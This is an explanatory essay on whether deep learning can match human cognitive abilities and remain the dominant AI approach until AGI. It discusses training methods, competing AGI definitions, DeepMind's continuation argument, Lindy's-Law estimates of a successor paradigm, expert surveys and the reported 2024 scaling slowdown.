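# Can deep learning match human abilities, and will it stay the leading approach until something does?

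## How deep learning works and what it means to match a person

Deep learning is a method of building artificial intelligence (AI). Developers take a neural network, a large mathematical function arranged in many layers, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. Frank Rosenblatt built a simple learning machine of this type, the perceptron, in the 1950s. Deep learning became the leading approach in AI after 2012, when a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Chatbots, machine translation and protein structure prediction now use it.

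Many AI researchers expect deep learning to remain the strongest approach until machines match people at most cognitive tasks, which is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Others think the method lacks something that people have. Both groups cite the gap between what these systems do and what people do. How strongly that gap supports either view depends on where the systems get their abilities and on what it means to match a person.

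### How a network learns

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers could do no more than a single layer of multiplying and adding. Training starts from random weights and requires a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the output is.

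The smallest possible model has one weight, w. Suppose it predicts a taxi fare in euros by multiplying the distance in kilometres by w, and w is currently 1.5. For a 2 km ride that cost €5, the model predicts €3. If the loss is the squared error, it is (3 − 5)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of the loss as w changes: 2 × (prediction − true fare) × distance, or 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger w would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 1.9, the prediction rises to €3.80 and the loss drops to 1.44. A second step takes w to 2.14 and the loss to about 0.52. Further steps bring w closer to 2.5, where the loss is zero.

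The procedure is the same for large networks, which have billions of weights or more. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slope for every weight in one pass, starting at the output and applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer back to the input. Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand or decides what a given weight will stand for, so developers find out what a finished network can do largely by testing it.

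### From pretraining to the harness

A large language model is a deep learning system that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 25% and 0.69 if it was 50%. Over a huge body of text, the weights that predict well also encode grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. The loss falls predictably as the network, the data and the compute (the amount of calculation) grow, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

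In reinforcement learning, the model learns from many scored attempts at a task rather than by copying the next word of a text. The score may come from a software test, a known answer or a human rater. If three of sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem reach the right answer, training shifts the weights so that the steps in those three become more probable. This can produce ways of working that no text spelled out, but only where somebody can tell good attempts from bad ones. Frontier models still use both pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's launch page for its current flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work.

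A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, but its performance still depends partly on test-time compute, the computation it does while answering. For example, a model may work through a long chain of reasoning before it commits to a result. Developers sell the same model at several effort settings, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, described those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as "a clear ladder to balance intelligence and cost".

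The other is the harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Its effect can be very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The better run was also the cheaper one, at $19,000 against $26,000. A score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together, and it is often unclear how to split the credit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, *The Horizon Gap* (2026)

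ends on the same difficulty: execution now depends more on the harness than on the model's own reliability, yet the two "remain hard to disentangle".

### Three ways of comparing a machine with a person

Suppose a company gives a model and a new clerk the same 100 expense claims to sort into the right accounts, and the model gets 97 right and the clerk 94. The model did better if we judge by the result.

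The company then runs the same batch on five different days. The clerk misses the same six claims each time, all of them in foreign currency, so a supervisor soon knows which ones to check. The model misses three each time, but which three varies, and by the end it has gotten twelve different claims wrong at least once. The clerk is more consistent, with 94 claims right on all five days compared with the model's 88.

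The clerk also needed less experience, learning the job from a two-page guide and ten worked examples, while the model needed 20,000 past claims. But if the company measures effort per claim, the model again does better, taking three seconds where the clerk takes four minutes.

Consistency matters most when steps depend on one another. A worker who gets each step right 97% of the time and cannot correct mistakes will finish a twenty-step job without error only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). For new jobs, the most important factor is sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. The essay *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT 5* gives the human example of learning to drive in a few dozen hours, though its author suspects that the term covers a mix of different abilities.

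Most published test scores measure only results. ARC-AGI-3 also counts moves, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This comparison covers effort within the game, but leaves out the model's earlier training and the testers' years of ordinary life.

The answer also depends on whether the system is compared with a median tester, a university graduate or a leading specialist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes measuring systems against human cognitive abilities one by one. In the procedure described in Google's blog post of the same title, researchers test the system on tasks it cannot have seen, give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults, and find where the system falls within the spread of human scores. The result is the share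 of adults the system outperforms at each ability, which is more useful than a yes or no.

### Definitions of AGI set different bars

The best-known definition of artificial general intelligence, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It requires both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each step. It does not exclude physical work.

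Google DeepMind's researchers grade AGI in levels. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for the level called "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This definition uses a much stronger comparison group than OpenAI's, but it excludes physical work such as plumbing and nursing.

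*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a third definition with a lower point of comparison, a well-educated adult. A system counts as AGI once it equals or surpasses such a person in both the range and the level of their mental skills. The definition excludes motor skills and specialised professional knowledge because it is meant to measure the mind and not its economic value. A machine could therefore meet this standard and still be unable to do most jobs. Another machine, with the help of a good harness, could do most paid work yet fail a basic test of memory.

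These differences move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, compares two answers from one large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines.

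They also explain much of the disagreement over whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes the company has reached AGI but left users to judge for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Analysts at the research firm Forrester classed the model as an early form of competent AGI, while conceding that it learns only within a session and collaborates unreliably, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim. Forrester and the AGI Society disagree more about what should count as AGI than about what the model did.

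### The profile behind a score of 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of intelligence testing. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. They then graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
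| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in storing new memories. The memory tests use everyday tasks, such as recalling what was said yesterday or applying a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week. GPT-5 also scored none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. Ten of the thirty points it gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked as tested.

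The total score is less trustworthy than the scores for the ten separate abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable, that different graders could reach different scores, and that a system with 90% overall but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. Adding the ten scores hides such a gap. If every ability is necessary, multiplying them is at least as defensible, and GPT-5's total would then be zero because it scored zero on at least one ability.

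The score also depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the whole system built around it. Users often work around the missing memory by giving a model long documents or connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and give them little credit, arguing that they become expensive and break down over days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who cares only whether the whole system gets the job done, including these tools, could fairly score it higher. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, identifies a related gap in the definition, which does not settle whether an ability counts if the system shows it only when prompted.

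A low score in the table doesn't necessarily show a limit of deep learning either. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Laura Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in a factual test on which Anthropic's Claude models did far better. They think ordinary research and engineering will close nearly every gap in the table. The exception is long-term memory, which they expect will need a breakthrough about as large as the reasoning models of 2024, though not a new paradigm. This is an informed judgement about future research, and the scores cannot confirm it.

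There seems to be no official score for a newer model. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is for a model that was by then a year old. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 can't substitute for a new score, because puzzles of that kind count toward on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven points out of ten. Even a perfect mark there would raise GPT-5's total only to 60%. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later, undated note on the essay, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in that forecast.

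### A large language model, or deep learning more broadly

The prediction that people will build AGI with deep learning is broader than the prediction that AGI will be a large language model, though people often confuse the two. Large language models are only one kind of deep learning system. Others include AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, and the networks that recognise faces or play Go.

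Evidence can therefore count against one prediction without affecting the other. If text turned out to be a poor source for learning how objects move and fall, that would count against language models, but not much against networks that learn from video or from a robot's own movements. For example, Khoja and Hiscott cite Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, for the view that machines may need more fundamental advances to grasp the physical world, but the alternatives he proposes are also neural networks. Doubts about the second prediction need different support, such as a rival method that overtakes neural networks, or a human ability that training by gradient descent persistently fails to produce.

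Shah and colleagues define the scope of their plans broadly, to cover models that learn through gradient descent, whatever the data. In an interview that Diario TI summarises, Brockman emphasises how a system behaves and adapts rather than any particular architecture.

Both predictions are imprecise. GPT-5 takes in images and sound, so "language model" is already a loose description of it. The harness around a model is ordinary software that programmers write by hand. If the first AGI were a network inside a lot of such software, supporters of deep learning and supporters of hybrid designs could both say they had been right.

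## The argument that deep learning will lead until machines match people

Section 3.1 of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the most complete published case that today's methods will keep their lead. They assume that the current paradigm, meaning the methods behind the best present systems, will remain the dominant way of increasing AI capability for the foreseeable future. The continuation argument is that the paradigm will lead until machines match people at most cognitive tasks, which is a stronger claim. Shah and colleagues weigh evidence only for the period up to about 2030, for which they think they can make informed estimates, though they expect the paradigm to last longer.

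### What belongs to the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues build their definition from three ideas: developers keep increasing compute and data, learning and search turn these inputs into abilities, and better algorithms get more out of each unit of input. Search means trying many possible moves or answers and keeping the best. Language models fit this definition, as does AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which combined deep networks with a search through possible moves. The definition also covers the harness around a model.

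Only a large change in how AI is built would break an assumption this broad. Samuel Albanie, who worked on this part of the paper, discussed possible changes with the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. The assumption would still hold if developers abandoned the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, or moved to evolutionary search, which improves a system through variation and selection and can work without gradient descent. It would fail if uploaded human brains took the lead, or if the leading systems resembled the expert systems of the 1980s, which apply rules that people write by hand. Albanie found it hard to name a change closer to present practice that would break the assumption.

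Filan pointed out that such a broad assumption is easier to believe but justifies fewer research decisions. It also covers more than deep learning. If developers dropped neural networks and used huge data centres to evolve ordinary computer programs, the current paradigm would continue, but deep learning would no longer lead. This difference hardly matters for the next few years, because nearly all the recent evidence that Shah and colleagues cite comes from neural networks. Over several decades, though, one prediction could prove right and the other wrong.

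### Two objections and six claims

Shah and colleagues identify two developments that would prove them wrong. Progress could slow to a crawl indefinitely before systems become capable of severe harm, or a new paradigm could replace the current one. They answer with six claims.

| Claim | Objection it answers | What it concerns | Their own verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress | Wall | Merits of the method | "Strongly supported" |
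| 2. These inputs can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years | Wall | Merits of the method | "Solid evidence" |
| 3. More of these inputs will keep bringing meaningful gains | Wall | Merits of the method | "Reasonable support", with some uncertainty |
| 4. Any newcomer would start far behind in expertise and capital | Replacement | Money and skills | None stated |
| 5. While progress continues, there is less incentive to invest in alternatives | Replacement | Incentives | True "on balance" |
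| 6. No mature alternative shows similar promise or speed | Replacement | Merits of the method | "Not decisive" |

The historical evidence is the strongest part of the case. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Algorithms improved at the same time, so the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Together, the two trends increased effective compute roughly elevenfold a year.

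Image recognition shows why general methods gain from this growth. Convolutional networks, the type that won the 2012 contest, are built on the useful assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Transformers assume less, so they have to learn more from data. They overtook convolutional networks only when pretrained on far more than the million images in ImageNet, the standard collection. Shah and colleagues see this as an example of a pattern the computer scientist Rich Sutton described in 2019, in which general methods that exploit growing compute eventually beat methods that rely on their designers' knowledge of the subject.

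Their evidence that the growth can continue is a study by the research group Epoch AI. It found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would be possible in 2030 despite limits on power, chips and data and the minimum time that a large network needs for each training step. But the run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies will presumably pay that only while each new model shows that the spending works, so claim 2 depends partly on claim 3.

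Claim 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Shah and colleagues infer from the track record that it would be surprising, though "certainly possible", if scaling stopped producing improvements. They cite studies in which average benchmark performance rises predictably with compute, but an average can rise while one ability fails to improve. Evidence on whether scaling kept producing improvements after 2024 is therefore more useful than another extrapolation from earlier years.

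Unlike the other claims, claims 4 and 5 could be true of a mediocre method. Companies have bought chips, built data centres and trained engineers for deep learning. The cost of training frontier systems rose by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2024. If a small group now invented a method that needed half as much data as gradient descent but ran badly on existing chips, it would have to compete against systems with perhaps a thousand times its compute. Any large company that switched to the new method would lose the value of much of its existing investment.

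Shah and colleagues point out that a cheaper alternative becomes more valuable as training becomes more expensive, which counts against deep learning keeping its lead. If a training run costs $100 billion, a method that halves the cost saves $50 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of speculative research. They still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of investment, which is a reasonable guess for the next five years but less so for the next twenty.

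The shortage of rivals is hard to interpret for the same reason. If companies put little money into alternatives, those alternatives will look immature whatever their potential, and some researchers complain about this concentration of funding. Claim 6 therefore adds less to the case than it seems to, because we would expect the same shortage if claims 4 and 5 were true. Shah and colleagues concede that there have been many paradigm shifts in the past and that they cannot know about everything under development.

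### Why a safety plan depends on the prediction

The two objections have different consequences for Shah and colleagues. If progress stalls, much of their safety research would become irrelevant, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a new paradigm replaces deep learning, they would have to fundamentally rethink their plan.

This is because the plan relies on training. One of its central techniques is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge whether another system's action was good or bad, and developers then train that system on the judgement. There is no obvious way to use such judgements to train an expert system or an uploaded brain. Shah and colleagues also want measures that developers could put in place at short notice, in case powerful systems arrive soon, which favours those that fit existing training methods.

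Part of their reasoning is practical, since nobody can plan for the risks of AI without some model of how people will build it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar case in 2016. He used the term "prosaic" AGI for a system that replicates human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He noted that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of compute and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that required an understanding of how thinking works.

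Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was more than 10%. He thought this was enough to justify working on its safety immediately, because researchers could already describe roughly what such a system would look like and did not need to wait for a missing insight. If AGI turned out to be something else, he expected that it would still use many of the same techniques and much of the work would carry over.

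Christiano said that existing ideas might be enough to produce AGI and gave this a modest probability. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind make a different claim, that existing methods will probably stay ahead of the alternatives, and they use this as their baseline for planning.

### Two uses of the gap

Supporters and critics both argue from the gap between machines and people. Supporters say the gap shrinks as compute and data grow. While that continues, companies have no reason to switch methods, which is also the mechanism behind claim 5. Critics say the gap comes from a missing ingredient, so more compute and data won't close it.

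The psychologist Steven Pinker described the dispute in an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, when GPT-3 was current. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis, two critics of deep learning, had collected its silly mistakes. Pinker asked whether larger models with more training examples would stop making them, and whether critics who then found new mistakes would merely be moving the goalposts. He added that scaling up neural networks could be the best way to build capable machines even if people don't think the way neural networks do.

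A shrinking gap between models and people does not show that the gap will close. Suppose people make mistakes on 2% of the tasks in some category and a model makes them on 40%. After a tenfold increase in compute, the model's rate is 20%, and after another it is 10%. If each further increase also halves the rate, three more would bring it to 1.25%, below the human rate. In a second category, the same two increases take the model's rate from 40% to 30% to 26.7%. Each increase removes two thirds of the errors above 25%, so the rate will never fall below 25%, however much compute is added. The first increase alone would look like progress in both categories.

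Real measurements are rarely this clear. In the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, mathematics improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while memory storage stayed at zero. A missing ingredient would explain the lack of progress on memory, but so would developers putting their effort into mathematics instead. A fairer test would be whether a gap remains after several developers have seriously tried to close it.

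When a gap closes, it can also be unclear whether the current paradigm closed it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, developers began to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, which probably explains much of the improvement in mathematics. A critic can call this the missing ingredient, but under DeepMind's definition it is an algorithmic improvement within the current paradigm. That definition is so broad that almost any ingredient involving learning or search would count in the paradigm's favour.

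Some critics fault neural networks in general, while others point to particular abilities that current systems lack. *The AI Race*, a journal paper, groups game-playing programs, image generators and chat assistants together because all of them use deep neural networks, and concludes that current architectures are a poor basis for AGI. AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI research, convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers to assess current systems. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that these systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack the structured memory for past events that people have. The panel's list is more useful than a general verdict because researchers can check each item against newer models.

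### Staying ahead and being good enough

Deep learning could remain the strongest approach until AGI arrives and still be unable to produce it. Similarly, propeller aircraft were the fastest aeroplanes for decades and improved steadily, but none ever flew faster than sound in level flight. A rocket-powered aircraft did so first, in 1947. A correct prediction in 1935 that propellers would lead for some years would not have justified concluding that they would break the sound barrier.

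The opposite mistake is also possible. Deep learning might be able to reach AGI, but another method could get there sooner or more cheaply.

Most of DeepMind's argument is only about whether a rival approach will overtake deep learning. DeepMind argues that the rivals lack money, skills and maturity, but that would hold them back even if deep learning were stuck. Claims 1 to 3 do bear on whether deep learning can match people, but they are about "meaningful" gains, which could continue for years without adding up to AGI. If progress stopped short of human abilities and no rival appeared, deep learning would stay the leading approach indefinitely without producing AGI.

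Shah and colleagues themselves say that present networks may never learn to form new concepts while working on a problem, as people do. Language models can adapt to their input, but much less powerfully, and they suspect that reasoning this powerful may require significant architectural innovation. They trace the problem to the way current architectures process training text in parallel, which makes pretraining fast at the expense of some of the ability to carry out long sequences of dependent steps. Their definition of the paradigm would still include a new architecture, so they can consistently expect the paradigm to continue and today's networks to fall short.

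### How soon a successor could arrive

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common conclusion that AGI must be far away if deep learning or language models turn out not to be enough. He arranges the history of AI like a family tree, running from neural networks in the 1950s through the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017) to chatbots (2022) and test-time compute (2024). He asks where on this tree the line to AGI would branch off. Yann LeCun places the branch before language models but possibly after deep learning. Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else.

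Alexander estimates the wait for a successor using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The reasoning assumes that today falls at a random point in a method's period of dominance. There is then a 25% chance that today falls in the last quarter of that period, when the time remaining is at most a third of the time already elapsed. The transformer is nine years old in 2026, so by this reasoning there is a 25% chance that its dominance will end within three years.

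If a method has led for T years, the chance that a successor arrives within the next t years is t/(T + t). The transformer has led for nine years, so the chance of a successor is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. Deep learning has led for 16 years, so the chance of a successor reaches 25% after 5.3 years, which Alexander rounds to five, and 50% after 16. He does not halve the median to get the 25% point because the distribution has a long tail. Half the transformer's median is 4.5 years, and the chance of a successor by then is already 33%.

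The result depends heavily on the starting date. The table applies the formula to four of Alexander's own milestones.

| Counting from | Years elapsed by 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
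| Test-time compute (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |

It makes sense that larger changes take longer, but nobody knows how large a change AGI requires, and the formula does not estimate this. The dates are also debatable. Most of the basic ideas behind neural networks were in place by the 1980s, but the method took off only when large datasets and fast chips became available. The 1967 row therefore includes decades in which neural networks existed but were not the leading approach.

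The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask about the next paradigm when the present one has just had a great success or seems to be in trouble. The chance of a successor also depends on how well the present one is doing. Alexander himself argues that frontier companies will not risk new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. A successor should therefore take longer than the formula implies while scaling works, but come sooner after a real slowdown, because companies would search harder.

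Alexander believes that the formula overstates the wait on balance, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI systems will soon add to their work. The intervals between his later milestones shrink from 43 years to seven, five and two, which seems to support him. But recent advances are easier to remember than old ones, and chatbots were a smaller change than deep learning. Claims 4 and 5 from DeepMind also suggest a longer wait.

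Filan raised a related calculation with Albanie, reasoning that if a paradigm has lasted twelve years without a change, the chance of a change in any one year is around one in twelve. The rule he had in mind, Laplace's rule of succession, has almost the same formula as Lindy's Law. It gives a paradigm that has lasted T years a t/(T + 1 + t) chance of losing its place in the next t years. For a twelve-year-old paradigm, the chance over the five years to 2030 is 28%, which is a substantial risk for an assumption at the base of a safety plan. Albanie answered that the team would very probably revise its plan within that period anyway.

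A successor would also have to supply what AGI needs. If there is a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years, and half of all such advances would supply it, the chance of getting the necessary advance in that time is 12.5%. Developers would still have to build on it, but Alexander expects that to be quick. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but mostly because developers had to scale up, and today's companies already have the compute. He thinks progress would resume wherever language models had stopped.

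This is plausible if the new method can use existing chips and data efficiently from the start. If it cannot, the outcome depends on luck. Alexander's numbers are best read as a reply to overconfidence. They don't give a reliable date for AGI, but they do undermine the inference that AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm.

### The brain as evidence

Alexander also argues from the human brain, which is a neural network and has general intelligence. He concludes that AGI will very likely use neural networks too, and probably deep learning, which he considers a reasonable though inexact way to reproduce the brain's learning algorithms on computers.

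The brain proves that some network of neurons can have general intelligence, but not that the first machine to have it will be a neural network. Brains could play chess long before computers could, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search and hand-built rules for evaluating positions. Neural networks overtook such programs only later. Alexander can reply that general intelligence is far harder to write down as rules than chess, and that attempts to do so have a poor record, which makes his first step fairly strong.

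The step from neural networks to deep learning is weaker. The artificial units in a deep network are drastic simplifications of neurons, and scientists do not know what rule the brain uses to learn, or whether it resembles backpropagation. The essay *Foom & Doom 2* starts from the same evidence but predicts that future AGI will use the algorithmic tricks of the human brain. It classes this as machine learning, with scaled-up learning algorithms at its centre, but says that nobody has invented the algorithm yet and that the differences between kinds of machine learning matter enormously.

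DeepMind's definition would probably include such a system, since it would learn and benefit from compute. Whether it counted as deep learning would depend on how it learned. The evidence from the brain therefore supports the current paradigm, broadly defined, more than it supports training by gradient descent.

### A 95% forecast and a sceptical survey

Forecasters and researchers appear to disagree sharply about whether deep learning will lead until machines match people. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict future events, Matthew Barnett asked *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In November 2024, the median answer among 267 forecasters was 95% and the mean was 85.1%.

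The difference between the median and the mean suggests that a minority gave much lower answers, and that forecasters disagreed more than the median alone shows. For example, if 88% of forecasters had answered 95% and the remaining 12% had answered 10%, the median would be 95% and the mean 84.8%.

The AAAI panel report includes a survey of 475 people. According to The Decoder, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. The Decoder's headline mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

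Both results can be right, because a system can be based on deep learning without being a scaled-up version of what exists now. Someone might give a 20% chance that scaling current approaches is enough, 70% that AGI will need new ideas on top of deep learning, and 10% that it will come from something else. This person would answer in the AAAI survey that scaling is unlikely to work, and would give a 90% chance on Metaculus that the first AGI will be based on deep learning. The 76% is the share of respondents who doubted that scaling would work, and does not mean that they gave it a 24% chance.

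The two groups also differ in background, and neither is an obvious authority on the question. About two thirds of the AAAI respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Forecasters on Metaculus need no background in AI, though they have a track record to protect. Academics may know more about the weaknesses of current systems, but they have less access to the largest models and a greater professional interest in alternatives.

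Some of the disagreement goes beyond definitions. In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered the question thought that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic AI, meaning methods that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. A quarter put the share at 75% or more. What a percentage of techniques would measure is unclear, but people who give such answers do not expect AGI to be a neural network with minor additions. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since experts with the same training and data still reach very different conclusions.

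Both polls also predate GPT-5. The more recent forecasts that Sarma and colleagues collected up to early 2026 have moved towards earlier dates for AGI, but they don't cover which methods people will use to build it.

The later AGI arrives, the more time there is for another method to replace deep learning. If AGI comes in 2030, Lindy's Law gives a 20% chance that something as revolutionary as deep learning will have arrived by then. For 2047, the median in the large survey of AI researchers, the chance is 57%. Strictly applied, the rule would allow 95% confidence that deep learning will lead until AGI only if AGI were less than a year away. Most of the Metaculus forecasters must therefore expect deep learning to last longer than the rule predicts, or expect its successor to be another form of deep learning.

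## The slowdown reported in 2024 and what followed

The weakest of DeepMind's claims about scaling, that more compute will keep bringing meaningful gains, came into doubt in late 2024. Several companies had trained much larger models, and news reports described the results as disappointing. Whether the results were disappointing depends on how much improvement the larger training runs should have brought.

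### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss falls as a small power of compute:

L = a × C^(−0.05)

The loss L falls with training compute C according to L = aC^(−0.05), where a is a constant that depends on the data and the design of the network. If C grows tenfold, the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so it drops by about 11%. Each further tenfold increase dependably removes about 11% of the remaining loss. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

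A more careful version of the formula includes a floor, a minimum loss that remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. Only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks. If the loss is 0.8 and the floor is 0.5, ten times the compute with the same exponent removes 11% of the remaining 0.3, or 4% of the total loss. The supply of text is also a constraint. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best use of ten times the compute is to train a network about three times larger on about three times as much text.

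*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range but notes cases where simple versions break down.

### Why a smooth loss curve hides abilities

The loss is an average over every token (a word or word fragment) in the test text, so a large change in one ability can have little effect on it. Suppose one token in a thousand completes a calculation. A weak model gives the right answer a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6 on that token. A better model gives it 90%, for a loss of 0.1. This improvement takes the model from almost always wrong to usually right at arithmetic, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.0045.

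Errors also compound on long tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% lifts the chance of finishing a twenty-step job without error from 12% to 67%. Users therefore experience steady improvement per step as a tool going from useless to useful within a year.

Developers can therefore forecast an unbuilt model's loss far better than they can forecast what it will do. This limits how well a scaling law can predict whether models will match people. The law can hold exactly while models still lack a particular human ability, and models can also gain an ability without any bend in the loss curve.

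### The reports of late 2024 and GPT-4.5

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, told Reuters that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he explained in a conference talk that compute keeps growing but training data does not, because there is only one internet.

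OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put its pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. Public estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are about 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a nearly seventyfold increase. With a scaling-law exponent of 0.05, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 should lower the loss by 19% and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 by 11%. The smaller improvement was therefore roughly what the scaling law predicted, because compute increased much less.

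According to a summary published by the software company Weights & Biases, OpenAI judged the run by the model's loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It did not rely on public tests because models trained on the web have often seen the questions or close variants.

GPT-4.5 was hard to justify as a product. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. On a 2024 mathematics competition for strong school students, OpenAI reported scores of 37% for GPT-4.5, 9% for GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within five months of its release.

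### Reasoning models and Epoch's index

By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had found another way to use compute. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI reported 83% for o1 against 13% for GPT-4o. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute. OpenAI announced its successor, o3, in December 2024 and said o3 had used about ten times as much training compute as o1.

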